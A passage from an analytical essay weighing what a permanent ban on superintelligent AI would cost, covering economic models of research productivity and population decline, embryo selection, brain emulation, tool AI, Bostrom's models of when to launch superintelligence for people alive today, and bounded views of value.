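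Defenders of strict necessity can compare humans to chimpanzees. A million chimpanzees with ten million years would not discover physics, and some important achievements may be beyond humans in the same way. The physicist David Deutsch has argued, in contrast, that humans crossed a threshold that chimpanzees did not. With language, writing and computers, he argues, people can in principle follow any explanation one step at a time. Deutsch seems right about what is possible in principle, but his argument sets no limit on how long the steps would take.

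### Whether research is running down

Scientific progress without superintelligence might be too slow if discoveries keep requiring more research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treated economic growth as the product of the number of researchers and their productivity, and measured both across a range of industries, products and firms. They found that the number of researchers had risen substantially while their productivity had fallen sharply. Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computer chip density, which takes more than 18 times as many researchers to sustain as it did in the early 1970s.

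Charles Jones, one of the four economists behind that result, later asked what happens when the supply of people shrinks as well. In the main model of Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth*, income per person rises with the stock of ideas, *A*, and that stock grows at the rate

α*N*^λ / *A*^β

where *N* is the number of people, α is a constant, λ sets how much a larger population speeds up discovery, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. The evidence from 2020 suggests a β of about 3 if λ is 1, or about 2 if λ is three-quarters. With a β of 3, each doubling of the stock of ideas cuts the growth rate that a given population can sustain to an eighth. To keep incomes growing at 2 per cent a year, the research workforce would then have to grow at 6 per cent a year and double about every 12 years. Ten million researchers, very roughly the number at work today, would outnumber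 the present population of the world after about 110 years. Humans alone can't keep that up.

The population is also unlikely to keep growing. A stable population needs slightly more than two children per woman, and the 2019 United Nations figures that Jones used were 1.8 for the United States, 1.7 for China, 1.4 for Japan and 1.3 for Italy and Spain. If the population falls by 1 per cent a year and income growth starts at 1 per cent, he finds that income per person levels off for good at 60 to 90 per cent above today's. In an older family of models associated with the economist Paul Romer, where ideas don't get harder to find, it levels off at about 2.7 times today's. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet. Progress stops because new ideas come from people, and a population that shrinks by 1 per cent a year will live only as many more years in total as today's population would live in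 a century.

A population that merely stops growing does much better. Jones notes that living standards then rise without limit, though ever more slowly. The table, calculated from his equations, shows how slowly, starting from growth of 1 per cent a year. The ranges cover his two values of β.

| Years from now | Income per person, constant population | Income per person, population falling 1% a year |
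|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 to 1.7 times today's | 1.4 to 1.6 times today's |
| 1,000 | 3 to 5 times | 1.6 to 1.9 times, with fewer than 400,000 people left |
| 10,000 | 7 to 14 times | Nobody left |
| 1 million | 31 to 141 times | Nobody left |
| 10 million | 67 to 447 times | Nobody left |

Ten million years of slowing progress would raise incomes only as much as four to six centuries of steady 1 per cent annual growth. Even growth this slow may be enough to reach the stars. A thousand-tonne ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light has kinetic energy equal to about nine months of the world's current energy use. If energy use rose in step with income, a civilisation 67 times richer would use that much in four days. It would still have to build a ship that works for decades and can slow down on arrival, and we can't tell from income figures whether it could.

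The slow path is also very sensitive to β. With a constant population, a thousandfold rise in income takes 50 million years if β is 2 and 33 billion years, more than twice the present age of the universe, if β is 3. If settling a galaxy required that much wealth, a civilisation without superintelligence would lose a few per cent of the future if β were 2, and would probably never settle the galaxy if β were 3.

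### Whether the trends would last

The data behind these models cover less than a century of research, and ten million years is a hundred thousand times as long. A population of eight billion that shrank by 1 per cent a year would fall to one person in about 2,300 years, so either the birth rate recovers before then or humanity dies out. The Empty Planet is therefore more a threat to survival than a description of how a long-lived civilisation would stagnate.

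Jones says that his results are not a forecast, and he lists ways out. AI could make people so much better at producing ideas that living standards keep rising even as the population falls. Medicine could reduce mortality to zero, so that the population grows despite low fertility. Or groups that have many children, such as the ultra-Orthodox community in Israel, whose women have averaged more than seven children in recent decades, could come to make up most of humanity. A group of one million that grew by 2 per cent a year while eight billion others shrank by 1 per cent would outnumber them in 300 years, if its children kept their parents' habits. That is a lot to assume over three centuries, but only one such group would need to succeed at some point in a million years. None of these ways out strictly requires superintelligence.

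He also finds that when families choose how many children to have, a society that waits too long to adopt the best policy can be trapped. By then it has so much knowledge per person that an extra person adds too little to be worth the cost, so even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet. If knowledge also decayed at a steady rate, living standards would fall instead of levelling off. Something like this may have happened on a small scale. The economist Michael Kremer observed that Tasmania's stock of technology declined over thousands of years and that the small population of nearby Flinders Island died out, though he thought such losses mattered little for the world as a whole.

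Economists also disagree about whether ideas are getting harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of every US firm over 45 years. Patents per unit of research spending rose, and firms whose patenting grew faster also saw faster growth in output per worker. That link held fairly steady throughout, but the growth that firms achieved apart from their patents declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* takes a similar view, suggesting that ideas may just be harder to sell.

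Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since a firm can file more of them for smaller advances, and the result for computer chips doesn't depend on patents. But if Fort and colleagues are right, the case that superintelligence is necessary is weaker, because it assumes that the world is short of researchers. Agglomerations' *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* explains that adding vast numbers of AI researchers would help if the main constraint is falling output per researcher, but that they may face the same difficulty as human researchers if the problem is turning inventions into growth.

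History offers a reason for optimism about human science. According to *Where I have landed on ideas getting harder to find*, a short Progress Forum post, ideas do get harder to find, but people also get better at finding them. Growth has accelerated over the long run, and the slowdown of the past fifty years is the exception. The post predicts that this pattern will continue for the foreseeable future, but no growth could continue for a million years. Even 1 per cent a year for ten thousand years would multiply income by about 10⁴³, more than any plausible use of the reachable galaxies could support. A civilisation with superintelligence would therefore also level off, but sooner. Over millions of years, the speed of growth matters much less than whether the civilisation without superintelligence stops at a lower level.

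### Better minds and copied minds

Making people cleverer is one way to raise that ceiling without building AI. Yudkowsky and Soares want to engineer geniuses as preparation for superintelligence, not as a substitute for it. But a civilisation could enhance people and never build superintelligence.

The most developed method is embryo selection. A fertility clinic creates several embryos, reads the DNA of each, adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants associated with intelligence, and implants the embryo with the highest score. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos could add about 11 IQ points if the scores were accurate, which they are not yet. A 2019 analysis led by Shai Carmi, a geneticist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, put the gain from the scores then available at about 2.5 points. Much larger gains would require growing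 eggs and sperm from stem cells and repeating the selection over many generations in the laboratory, which nobody has done with human cells. Each group of enhanced children would also take twenty years or more to grow up, which would be a serious drawback in a race against AI but would hardly matter over ten thousand years.

The benefit of cleverer researchers also depends on β. In Jones's model with a constant population, a permanent tenfold rise in research effort makes people in the distant future only 2.2 to 2.4 times richer than they would otherwise be. Even a millionfold rise makes them only 100 to 180 times richer. This limit applies to superintelligence as much as to enhanced humans, unless research effort keeps growing. Researchers that run on computers could sustain that growth, because a richer economy can build more computers, which do more research and make the economy richer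 still. People can't multiply in that way. But AGI no cleverer than a good scientist would have the same advantage, because it comes from being able to manufacture researchers.

So would whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular person's brain into software. In the project Anders Sandberg and Bostrom described in 2008, engineers would scan a brain in enough detail to capture its structure, work out how each part behaves, and simulate the whole on a computer. If it worked, the simulation would remember the person's childhood and think as the person did.

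Neuroscientists are a very long way from emulating a human brain. They mapped the 302 nerve cells of a tiny roundworm in 1986, and in 2024 a large collaboration published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 nerve cells. A human brain has roughly 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what a simulation needs, such as the strength of each connection and how it changes with learning. Even the worm's behaviour has proved hard to reproduce from its diagram. Bostrom warned in his 2014 book that research on emulation might produce brain-inspired AI before it produced a faithful copy of a brain, which would lead to what a ban was meant to prevent. Still, none of these obstacles looks permanent, and a civilisation with millions of years ahead of it would have time to scan slowly.

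### Tools instead of minds

Another option is to develop useful AI without building AGI or superintelligence. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, last revised March 2025) calls on governments to prevent the development of both. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI. He thinks danger arises when a system is highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable all at once. "Tool AI" lacks at least one of these properties. A bot that bids at auctions is autonomous but not general, and AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, is highly capable but narrow. Engineers could also connect several such components so that only the whole would be both general and capable, and people could monitor what passed between the parts.

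In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre claims that without superintelligence "we may lose surprisingly little". He points out that physics already has physicists, and that they need better instruments. He concedes that immortality and cures for all diseases would take longer, and considers this delay a real loss. In another chapter, *The choice before us*, he proposes holding AI's general ability at about the human level while leaving people free to go further later, with strong safety guarantees and after a global discussion.

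AlphaFold, a program from DeepMind, shows how much a narrow system can do. In 2020 it predicted the three-dimensional shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. Biologists had worked on this problem for fifty years, and two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The program has saved researchers a great deal of work, but it hasn't led to a large number of cures. Knowing a protein's shape is an early step in designing a drug, and about nine in ten drugs that reach human trials still fail there.

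Aguirre doesn't estimate what would be lost, and he judges by what people want today. Tools that deliver medicine, cheap energy and better products could satisfy nearly all of those wants and still leave humanity with a small fraction of what Bostrom thinks is possible. The essay is a good reply to the claim that a ban would keep the world poor and sick, but only a partial reply to the claim that it would give up humanity's chance to settle other galaxies.

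K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, goes further than Aguirre. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which many separate systems each perform a bounded task. A translation system, for example, might draw on deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but it only turns one text into another. Developing new AI systems is also a set of tasks, so AI can take over more and more of that work. Advances in AI could then lead to further advances without any single system that rewrites its own code. Drexler concludes that self-improving general agents would add little of value, since the services would already do everything people wanted from such agents.

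### Superintelligence under another name

Drexler's AI services can't show that humanity would manage without superintelligence, because he describes them as performing at a superintelligent level. *Reframing Superintelligence*, his 2018 talk at EA Global, presented them as the short path to superintelligence, with "comprehensive" playing the role of "general". *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, written after the arrival of large language models, proposed that the idea of superintelligence should include combinations of AI systems. If so, a strict ban on superintelligence would forbid a sufficiently capable collection of services. A ban on autonomous agents alone would allow it and so sacrifice very little of humanity's potential, though Drexler warns that the same services could empower bad actors and help somebody build a dangerous agent.

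Enhanced humans are not AI systems, however intelligent they become, so a ban on superintelligent AI would not cover them. Emulations are harder to classify. A copy of an ordinary person running at ordinary speed is no more intelligent than the original, but a copy running a thousand times faster would do a year of thinking every nine hours, and a million such copies could work together without sleep. Bostrom's 2014 book counts both great speed and large, well-organised groups as forms of superintelligence. By that standard, a thriving society of emulations would probably become superintelligent at some point without anyone deciding that it should.

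A defender of the argument could therefore say that every route to a great future ends in superintelligence of some kind. Using the word so broadly makes premise 2 much more plausible, but it also means that only a much broader ban would cause the catastrophe. A treaty that stops companies from training ever larger models, but leaves people free to improve their children and copy their brains, would close only one route to superintelligence in this broad sense. Humanity would have to close every route to lose everything, and Yudkowsky and Soares, who want an extremely strict ban on AI, recommend one of the others.

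### Ten million years with one thing forbidden

Suppose a free and inventive civilisation bans only superintelligent AI and keeps the ban for ten million years. It allows narrow AI, human enhancement and emulations that run at ordinary speed, and it neither destroys itself nor dwindles. These generous assumptions isolate what superintelligence would have contributed.

| Aim | Could it succeed? | Main obstacle |
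|---|---|---|
| Ending most diseases and slowing or reversing ageing | Very likely | Trials take decades, which is a short time on this scale |
| Making everyone many times richer than people are today | Yes | Growth becomes very slow if numbers stay constant |
| Settling the Milky Way | Probably | Building ships that last; at a tenth of the speed of light, crossing the galaxy takes about a million years |
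| Reaching the Virgo cluster | No | It is 50 million light years away, so superintelligence couldn't do it in that time either |
| Running human minds on computers | Possibly | Nobody knows whether a copied brain would work, or whether it would be conscious |
| Solving problems that defeat every team of human-level minds with good tools | No | Nobody can say whether any important problem is of this kind |
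| Creating minds far greater than any human's | Only by enhancing people | The ban itself |

Settling the galaxy would also ease the slowdown in research. The Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, and at Bostrom's cautious figure of ten billion people per star it could hold about 10²¹ people. With that many people, Jones's equations give a far higher income than for a constant population on Earth, although news of a discovery could take a hundred thousand years to cross the galaxy. A civilisation would therefore need superintelligence much less once it had spread beyond Earth. The need would be greatest in the early centuries, when everyone still lives on one planet and the population may be falling.

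Most of the disagreement is about the two rows on new kinds of mind. If the best things in the universe are the thoughts and experiences of minds far beyond ours, a world that never creates such minds loses those things, whatever else it achieves. Whether they are the best things is a dispute about value. But Bostrom's larger figure, 10³⁸ minds at once across the Virgo Supercluster, doesn't depend on such minds, because it counts minds of ordinary human power. The civilisation in this example could aim for that total if emulation worked and its engineers could build the computers, and the ban would only delay it. If the ban also covered emulations, nearly all of that total would be out of reach.

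## The cost to people alive today

If a civilisation took ten million years to end ageing, it would lose very little on the total view, but nobody alive today would benefit. A person-affecting view doesn't count people who would never exist under a ban, so on that view the main problem with forgoing superintelligence is the loss to the roughly eight billion people alive now. Nearly all of them will die within a century unless somebody finds a way to prevent it.

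Bostrom turned to this view at the end of his 2003 paper. He first supposed that nobody then alive would live long enough to use the resources of space. In that case, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive at the time. He called that a large disaster, but roughly the same size as world poverty, hunger and disease. Someone who held the view should therefore think it very important to reduce existential risk, but should not let that goal override all others.

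Bostrom then dropped the supposition. A breakthrough in AI or medicine might halt ageing within decades, and he thought it unwise to put the chance below 1 per cent, because forecasters of technology have such a poor record. People who lived to see the galaxies settled might enjoy billions of subjective years with much greater mental powers. He granted that extra money adds little to a rich person's happiness, but saw no clear reason why extra life and mental power should lose their value in the same way. If they don't, even a 1 per cent chance of them is worth a great deal. Extinction and delay are then both worse, because extinction would destroy that chance for everyone and delay would take it from people who die of old age in the meantime. Someone with a person-affecting view therefore has to weigh safety against speed, and can't always put safety first.

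Delay is therefore far worse on this view than on the total view. The table assumes that each person now alive has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, the rate Bostrom uses in his 2026 paper, and that people who die before superintelligence arrives gain nothing from it.

| Delay | Share of living people who miss out | Share of the future lost on the total view |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 2.5% | One part in 10⁹ |
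| Ten years | 22% | One part in 10⁸ |
| A century | 92% | One part in 10⁷ |
| Forever | 100% | Up to nearly everything |

Making a century-long halt permanent would cost people now alive only a further 8 per cent of what they stood to gain.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Yudkowsky and Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone else will eventually die too. Other critics have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, where survivors gain nothing. Bostrom compares it instead to heart surgery. Without a bypass, a patient with advanced coronary artery disease might live several more months, with a slowly rising risk of a fatal heart attack. The operation could kill the patient immediately, but if it succeeded,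 the patient would live many more years in better health.

The comparison makes the case for operating look more urgent than it is, because the patient has only months to live and the average person has decades. Bostrom's simplest model allows for this. He puts the average remaining life without superintelligence at 40 years, which is world life expectancy of about 73 minus a median age of a little over 30. With superintelligence, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. People who faced that risk every year would live for about 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

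(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

that is, when *x* is below about 97 per cent. Above that level, a permanent ban would be better for people now alive, if the only other option were to launch now.

The general condition is

*x* < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

Here m₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, and m₁ is the yearly chance after a successful launch. The weights q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. With a constant yearly risk *m*, a person lives another 1/*m* years on average, so expected well-being is q₀/m₀ if nobody launches and q₁/m₁ after a successful launch. The fraction in the formula is the first divided by the second. If a successful launch made life twice as good as well as much longer, the acceptable risk would rise to 98.6 per cent.

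This result depends mostly on the figure of 1,400 years. Bostrom calculates that the cutoff would fall to 33 per cent if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life. He also assumes that everyone gets the longer life. If only one person in a hundred did and the rest lived the usual 40 more years, the same arithmetic gives a cutoff of about 25 per cent. And he assigns a catastrophe a value of zero, though some failures could be worse than death. If failure were as bad as success is good, the cutoff would be 49 per cent.

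The model also leaves out who lives and who dies. In a footnote, Bostrom allows *x* to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, as well as the chance that everyone does. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 97 per cent of people would meet the condition, because 3 per cent of 1,400 years is 42 years, slightly more than 40. When a reader raised this, Bostrom replied that he did not mean the simple model to show that such a risk is acceptable. His later models are less extreme, but they still add up expected years of life across people.

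### How long to wait

If safety research lowers the risk each year, waiting may be better than either launching now or never launching. Bostrom lets the risk start at p₀ and fall by a constant fraction *g* each year. He turns *g* into a continuous rate, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), and finds that the launch date that gives living people the longest expected lives is

t\* = (1/*r*) · ln[p₀(m₀ + *r*) / (m₀ − m₁)]

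If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, they do best to launch immediately.

If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent of its current level each year, then *r* is about 0.105, m₀ is 1/40 or 0.025, and m₁ is 1/1,400 or about 0.0007. The expression in brackets comes to 2.68, its logarithm is 0.99, and the best wait is 0.99/0.105, or about 9.4 years. By then the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. People alive today would live about 910 more years on average with this wait, 700 with an immediate launch and 40 with no launch at all. About a fifth of them would die during the wait.

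The wait ends when the safety gained from another year of research no longer justifies the chance of dying during that year, which is 2.5 per cent for everyone. At first, a year's research raises the chance of a successful launch from 50 to 55 per cent, which is well worth waiting for. When the risk of a failed launch has fallen to 19 per cent, another year would raise the chance of success by only about two percentage points, which is not worth the wait. Under the formula, the risk at launch is (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + *r*), which does not depend on the starting risk. A world that starts at 95 per cent risk should therefore wait longer than one that starts at 50 per cent, but both should launch when the risk reaches 19 per cent.

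| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which launching becomes best | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.7 years |

The best wait before building superintelligence is short if safety research moves fast, because the work is soon done, and also if it moves very slowly, because waiting achieves so little. The wait is longest when the pace is between these extremes and the starting risk is high.

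These waits are probably too short, even if the rest of the model is right. A constant death rate of 2.5 per cent gives the right average for remaining life, but it puts too many deaths in the near future. The 170,000 daily deaths that Bostrom cites come to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. At that rate, the best time to launch in the worked example is after about 20 years, when the risk reaches 6 per cent. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the best wait is somewhat less than 20 years, but well above 9.4.

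### Discounting, caution and testing

Bostrom then adds complications, such as discounting future years of life. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a 40-year life expectancy is worth about 18 undiscounted years and a 1,400-year one about 33, so the longer life is worth less than twice the shorter one instead of 35 times as much. Each row of the table adds an assumption to the row above. The waits are Bostrom's, and the cutoffs follow from his equations.

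| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best wait (50% risk, falling 10% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400-year lives, no discounting | 97% | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 11.3 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | 72% | 6.7 years |
| Aversion to risk | 61% | 8.4 years |

Discounting favours delay if superintelligence only makes life longer, because the extra years are far away. If superintelligence also makes life better by a large enough margin, discounting favours haste, because impatient people want the improvement soon. Even so, with discounting and 10 per cent safety progress, it is best to keep waiting while the risk is above 34 per cent, however good life after the launch would be.

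The last row accounts for the fact that most people would refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. Bostrom gives each extra year slightly less value than the one before it, and bases the size of this decrease on studies in health economics. The decrease is fairly mild, since someone who valued years this way would still take the bet if the chance of winning were above 60 per cent. Many people would want much better odds before risking their lives, and for them the cutoff would be lower and the waits longer.

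Never launching is rarely best in these models. Without discounting, it is best only if the risk is about 97 per cent or more and is not expected to fall. At a risk of 99 per cent, for example, launching gives people an expected 14 years of life (1 per cent of 1,400), while not launching gives them 40. With a 3 per cent discount rate and no improvement in the quality of life, never launching is best at any constant risk above 44 per cent. If the risk starts at 99 per cent and falls by a thousandth of its level each year, the best wait is 825 years. At Bostrom's death rate, about nine of today's eight billion people would still be alive at the launch, so in practice this is a permanent ban. A person-affecting view can therefore support permanent relinquishment, but only for people who think the danger is very great and expect research to reduce it hardly at all.

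Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up when AGI first exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. In his scenarios, they cut the remaining risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few weeks or months and 25 per cent a year for about a year after that. Progress then slows to 5 or 10 per cent a year, and eventually to 2 per cent. Waiting a year just after AGI arrives therefore reduces risk far more than waiting a year now, so in many of these scenarios it is best to hurry towards AGI and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely.

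That plan requires good timing. Jack Clark of Anthropic suggests in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, that critics might compare it to catching a falling knife, which hurts you if you grab it too early and does harm below if you grab it too late. Bostrom himself lists many ways a badly run pause could backfire, including by never ending.

In another model, decision-makers don't know how dangerous the new system is and treat seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, as equally likely. Researchers test the system each time they have reduced the risk by another 20 per cent. A system with a 30 per cent risk fails 30 per cent of its tests. These tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent risk. They still help, because people can launch soon after a run of passes and hold back after a run of failures. Unless the system started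 out very dangerous, the best policy usually leads to a launch within a year or two of AGI. Bostrom adds that testing is useful only if the people in charge let the results change their plans. A ban that nobody may lift, whatever the tests find, gives up that benefit.

### What wealth alone would be worth

Bostrom's cutoffs are high mainly because of longer lives, and an economic model shows how much lower they would be without that gain. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept for faster economic growth. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of ending humanity, and society chooses how many years to run it. He says he made up the risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

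Continuing to run the AI is worth the risk as long as the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is below the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 here. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so their ratio is about 6. It rises as they get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. How quickly it rises depends on γ (gamma), which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. The last column of the table gives the largest one-off risk of extinction that people would accept in return for unlimited wealth. It is not in the paper but follows from its equations.

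| γ | Years of AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk accepted | Risk worth taking for unlimited wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | Any risk short of certainty |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% | 8% |

Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, that he was surprised that people with a γ of 1 would take a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. But if the yearly risk were 2 per cent instead of 1, the ratio would be 5, below the current value of 6, and society should stop at once whatever γ is.

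If γ is 2 or more, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life. At a γ of 2, unlimited wealth would raise an average American's well-being only from 6 to 7 on the model's scale. A permanent ban on an AI that brought riches but no extra years would therefore deprive that person of at most a seventh of the well-being they could have had. Jones includes future generations, but population size and the discount rate cancel out of his formula, so the result also holds for someone who cares only about people alive today.

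Longer lives change Jones's answer because their value doesn't run into the same ceiling as extra wealth. People can trade a risk of dying from AI directly against a risk of dying from cancer. Jones finds that even people with a γ of 3 would accept a risk of about 25 per cent if AI halved death rates. His results are therefore consistent with Bostrom's. Living people would lose a great deal through a ban if only superintelligence would greatly extend their lives, and much less if it would mainly make them richer.

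### Whose preferences count

The 2026 paper drew strong criticism, much of it about its choice of moral view. Häggström calls the passage that limits the analysis to existing people "a kind of deniability clause". He argues that if anyone objected that the conclusions were reckless, Bostrom could reply that he was only working out what one view implies. Häggström sees this as a motte-and-bailey, the tactic of making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. He thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis now and leaving the impersonal one for later.

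Bostrom has since said, in reply to readers, that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. He thinks it might be one part of a more plausible view, or one faction in a "moral parliament" where several ethical theories share power. He adds that governments already act on a far narrower view, since they care relatively little about foreigners and even less about people who might live thousands of years from now. This is a reasonable defence of the research but a weaker defence of its presentation, because the paper opens by comparing the development of superintelligence to risky surgery and only later mentions that the comparison covers only people alive today.

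Häggström also doubts that the models describe what living people want. He suspects that most would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of a thousand years. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their families, but expects its effects to roughly cancel out, since grandparents might accept a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren while young people might want an earlier one for the sake of their parents. Concern for people not yet born does not cancel out in this way, because future generations have nothing to gain from a hurried launch.

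Even a little concern for posterity makes a large difference. If people in the worked example would give up a tenth of their expected lifespan to make the future safer, they could wait nearly 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be about 6 per cent instead of 19. The models don't show that people who care somewhat about posterity should want to hurry, because shortening the wait by the last few years gains them little and adds a lot of risk.

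Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks it reasonable to require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone takes such a momentous step. The surgery analogy is weakest here, because a heart patient chooses for himself, while anyone who launches superintelligence chooses for everybody. The objection also applies, though less strongly, to a ban, which imposes an early death on dying people who would gladly have taken the risk. A majority vote would make the ban more legitimate but would not reduce their loss.

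### Living longer without superintelligence

If doctors learned to stop ageing without superintelligence, a ban would harm people alive today much less. Bostrom accepts this and suggests that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to launch AGI in 50 years' time. That would allow another half-century of safety research while exposing them to no more risk of death than a wait of less than ten years does now. He models safety progress in detail across eight scenarios but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is.

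The omission matters because the acceptable risk falls as medicine becomes more likely to give today's people 1,400-year lives even under a permanent ban. If the probability of that is *b*, the acceptable risk in the simple model is 97 × (1 − *b*) per cent instead of 97 per cent. It is 87 per cent if *b* is 10 per cent, and 49 per cent if *b* is 50 per cent. Bostrom could reply that a 10 per cent chance is already generous, because progress against ageing has been slow, and that it leaves his conclusion intact. He has also said that research on longevity, or on cryonics (preserving people at low temperatures in the hope of reviving them), would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile.

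### A full life

The old, the sick and the poor stand to gain more from an early launch of superintelligence, because they have less to lose if it goes wrong and less time to wait for a safer one. Bostrom shows that if policymakers give extra weight to the worse off, as many theories of social welfare do, the best launch date comes earlier. He points out that this holds even though poor countries have younger populations, because people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. That gap is much smaller than the gap in life expectancy at birth, which can be over 25 years between the richest and poorest countries.

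But someone might think that a life can be complete. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer than that brings little further benefit. On this view, the best wait would be significantly longer, because most of those 1,400 years would bring almost no benefit and the young, who have not yet had their 70 years, would have the most to lose from a failed launch. Strictly applied, the view would also remove most of the case against a ban, because the average person is about 30 and already expects to reach 70. If superintelligence added no years that mattered, the cutoff would be 1 − q₀/q₁, which is 50 per cent if life after the launch were twice as good and zero if it were no better.

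Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks it rests on confusing age with the illness, loneliness and loss of independence that now come with it. People restored to full health, among friends who were also going to live on, might value their 200th year as much as their 20th. He also cites a study that asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of their next year they would trade for being in excellent health. Over two-thirds would part with a month or less. This is good evidence that old people value the life they have left, but weaker evidence about how people would value a life of 1,400 years.

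### A large loss with a limit

If superintelligence would certainly have gone well and nothing else could have extended people's lives, a permanent ban would make each living person lose about 1,360 years of life. Across the whole population, that is about 11 trillion years, far more than any war or plague has taken. The loss on the total view is roughly ten billion billion times larger, at about 10³⁰ lives, or 10³² years, even if only biological humans count.

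Either loss can also be large while the other is small. If a ban lasted 200 years and then ended, everybody now alive would have died without the benefits, but humanity would keep nearly all its long-term potential. If a ban lasted forever but doctors ended ageing within 30 years, most people now alive would lose little, though their descendants might never reach most of what was possible. Only the permanent ban could be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, though the temporary one would be much worse for the people living through it.

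Under a permanent ban, each later generation would face the same choice, weighing its own chance of longer lives against the risk of a launch, and each that kept the ban would give up that chance. These losses would add up over time, but on a person-affecting view they are not a reason for people today to lift the ban. Keeping or lifting it will affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations hardly anyone would exist in both futures.

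## Views of value on which little would be lost

A permanent ban on superintelligence can be an enormous loss on both the total view and the person-affecting view, because on those views extra lives, or extra years, keep adding value. Many people doubt that they do, and on several alternative views humanity could forgo superintelligence and lose little, or even gain.

### When value has a ceiling

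Some philosophers think the value of the future has a maximum. In *No Easy Eutopia*, from the essay series *Better Futures*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) examine this idea using an imagined world they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live there at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer.

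They use gambles to measure how good common-sense utopia is. Extinction scores 0, and the best feasible future, which humanity would reach only if things went exceptionally well, scores 1. If a 50–50 gamble between these two is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, then common-sense utopia scores below 0.5. In their illustration, it scores 0.8 on a bounded view, which sets a ceiling on value, and 0.0001 on a linear view, which values resources in proportion to their quantity. Even 0.0001 is generous, because on a linear view an ideal society that filled the whole Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of what is possible.

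Building superintelligence is better than never building it when the transition risk is below 1 − *W*/*V*, where *W* and *V* are the values of the future without and with superintelligence. Suppose that people under a ban could reach common-sense utopia and that a successful launch would bring the best feasible future. On the scores above, the linear view then favours building at any risk below 99.99 per cent, while the bounded view favours it only at a risk below 20 per cent.

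On a bounded view, a ban loses little value only if the ceiling is low enough for an Earth-sized population to come close to it. Suppose that each extra life adds a little less value than the one before, on a curve given by 1 − e^(−*n*/*k*), where *n* is the number of good lives and *k* sets how quickly the curve flattens. If we choose *k* so that a world of a hundred billion people scores 0.8, a world that lasts as long with ten billion equally happy people scores only 0.15, and the acceptable risk rises to 85 per cent.

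Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that any plausible view sets such a low upper limit on value. A limit would most naturally apply to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains a vast number of other civilisations. Humanity could then change the total only slightly, and a bounded value function is approximately linear over such a small range. Someone with this view should therefore act almost exactly as someone with a linear view would, and regret a ban just as much.

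A defender can reply that the ceiling applies to the difference humanity makes, not to the universe as a whole. But such a view can rank one option below another even when the lower-ranked option has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total goodness. Defenders must also specify how good and bad things combine, and their choice can reverse the view's conclusion about a ban.

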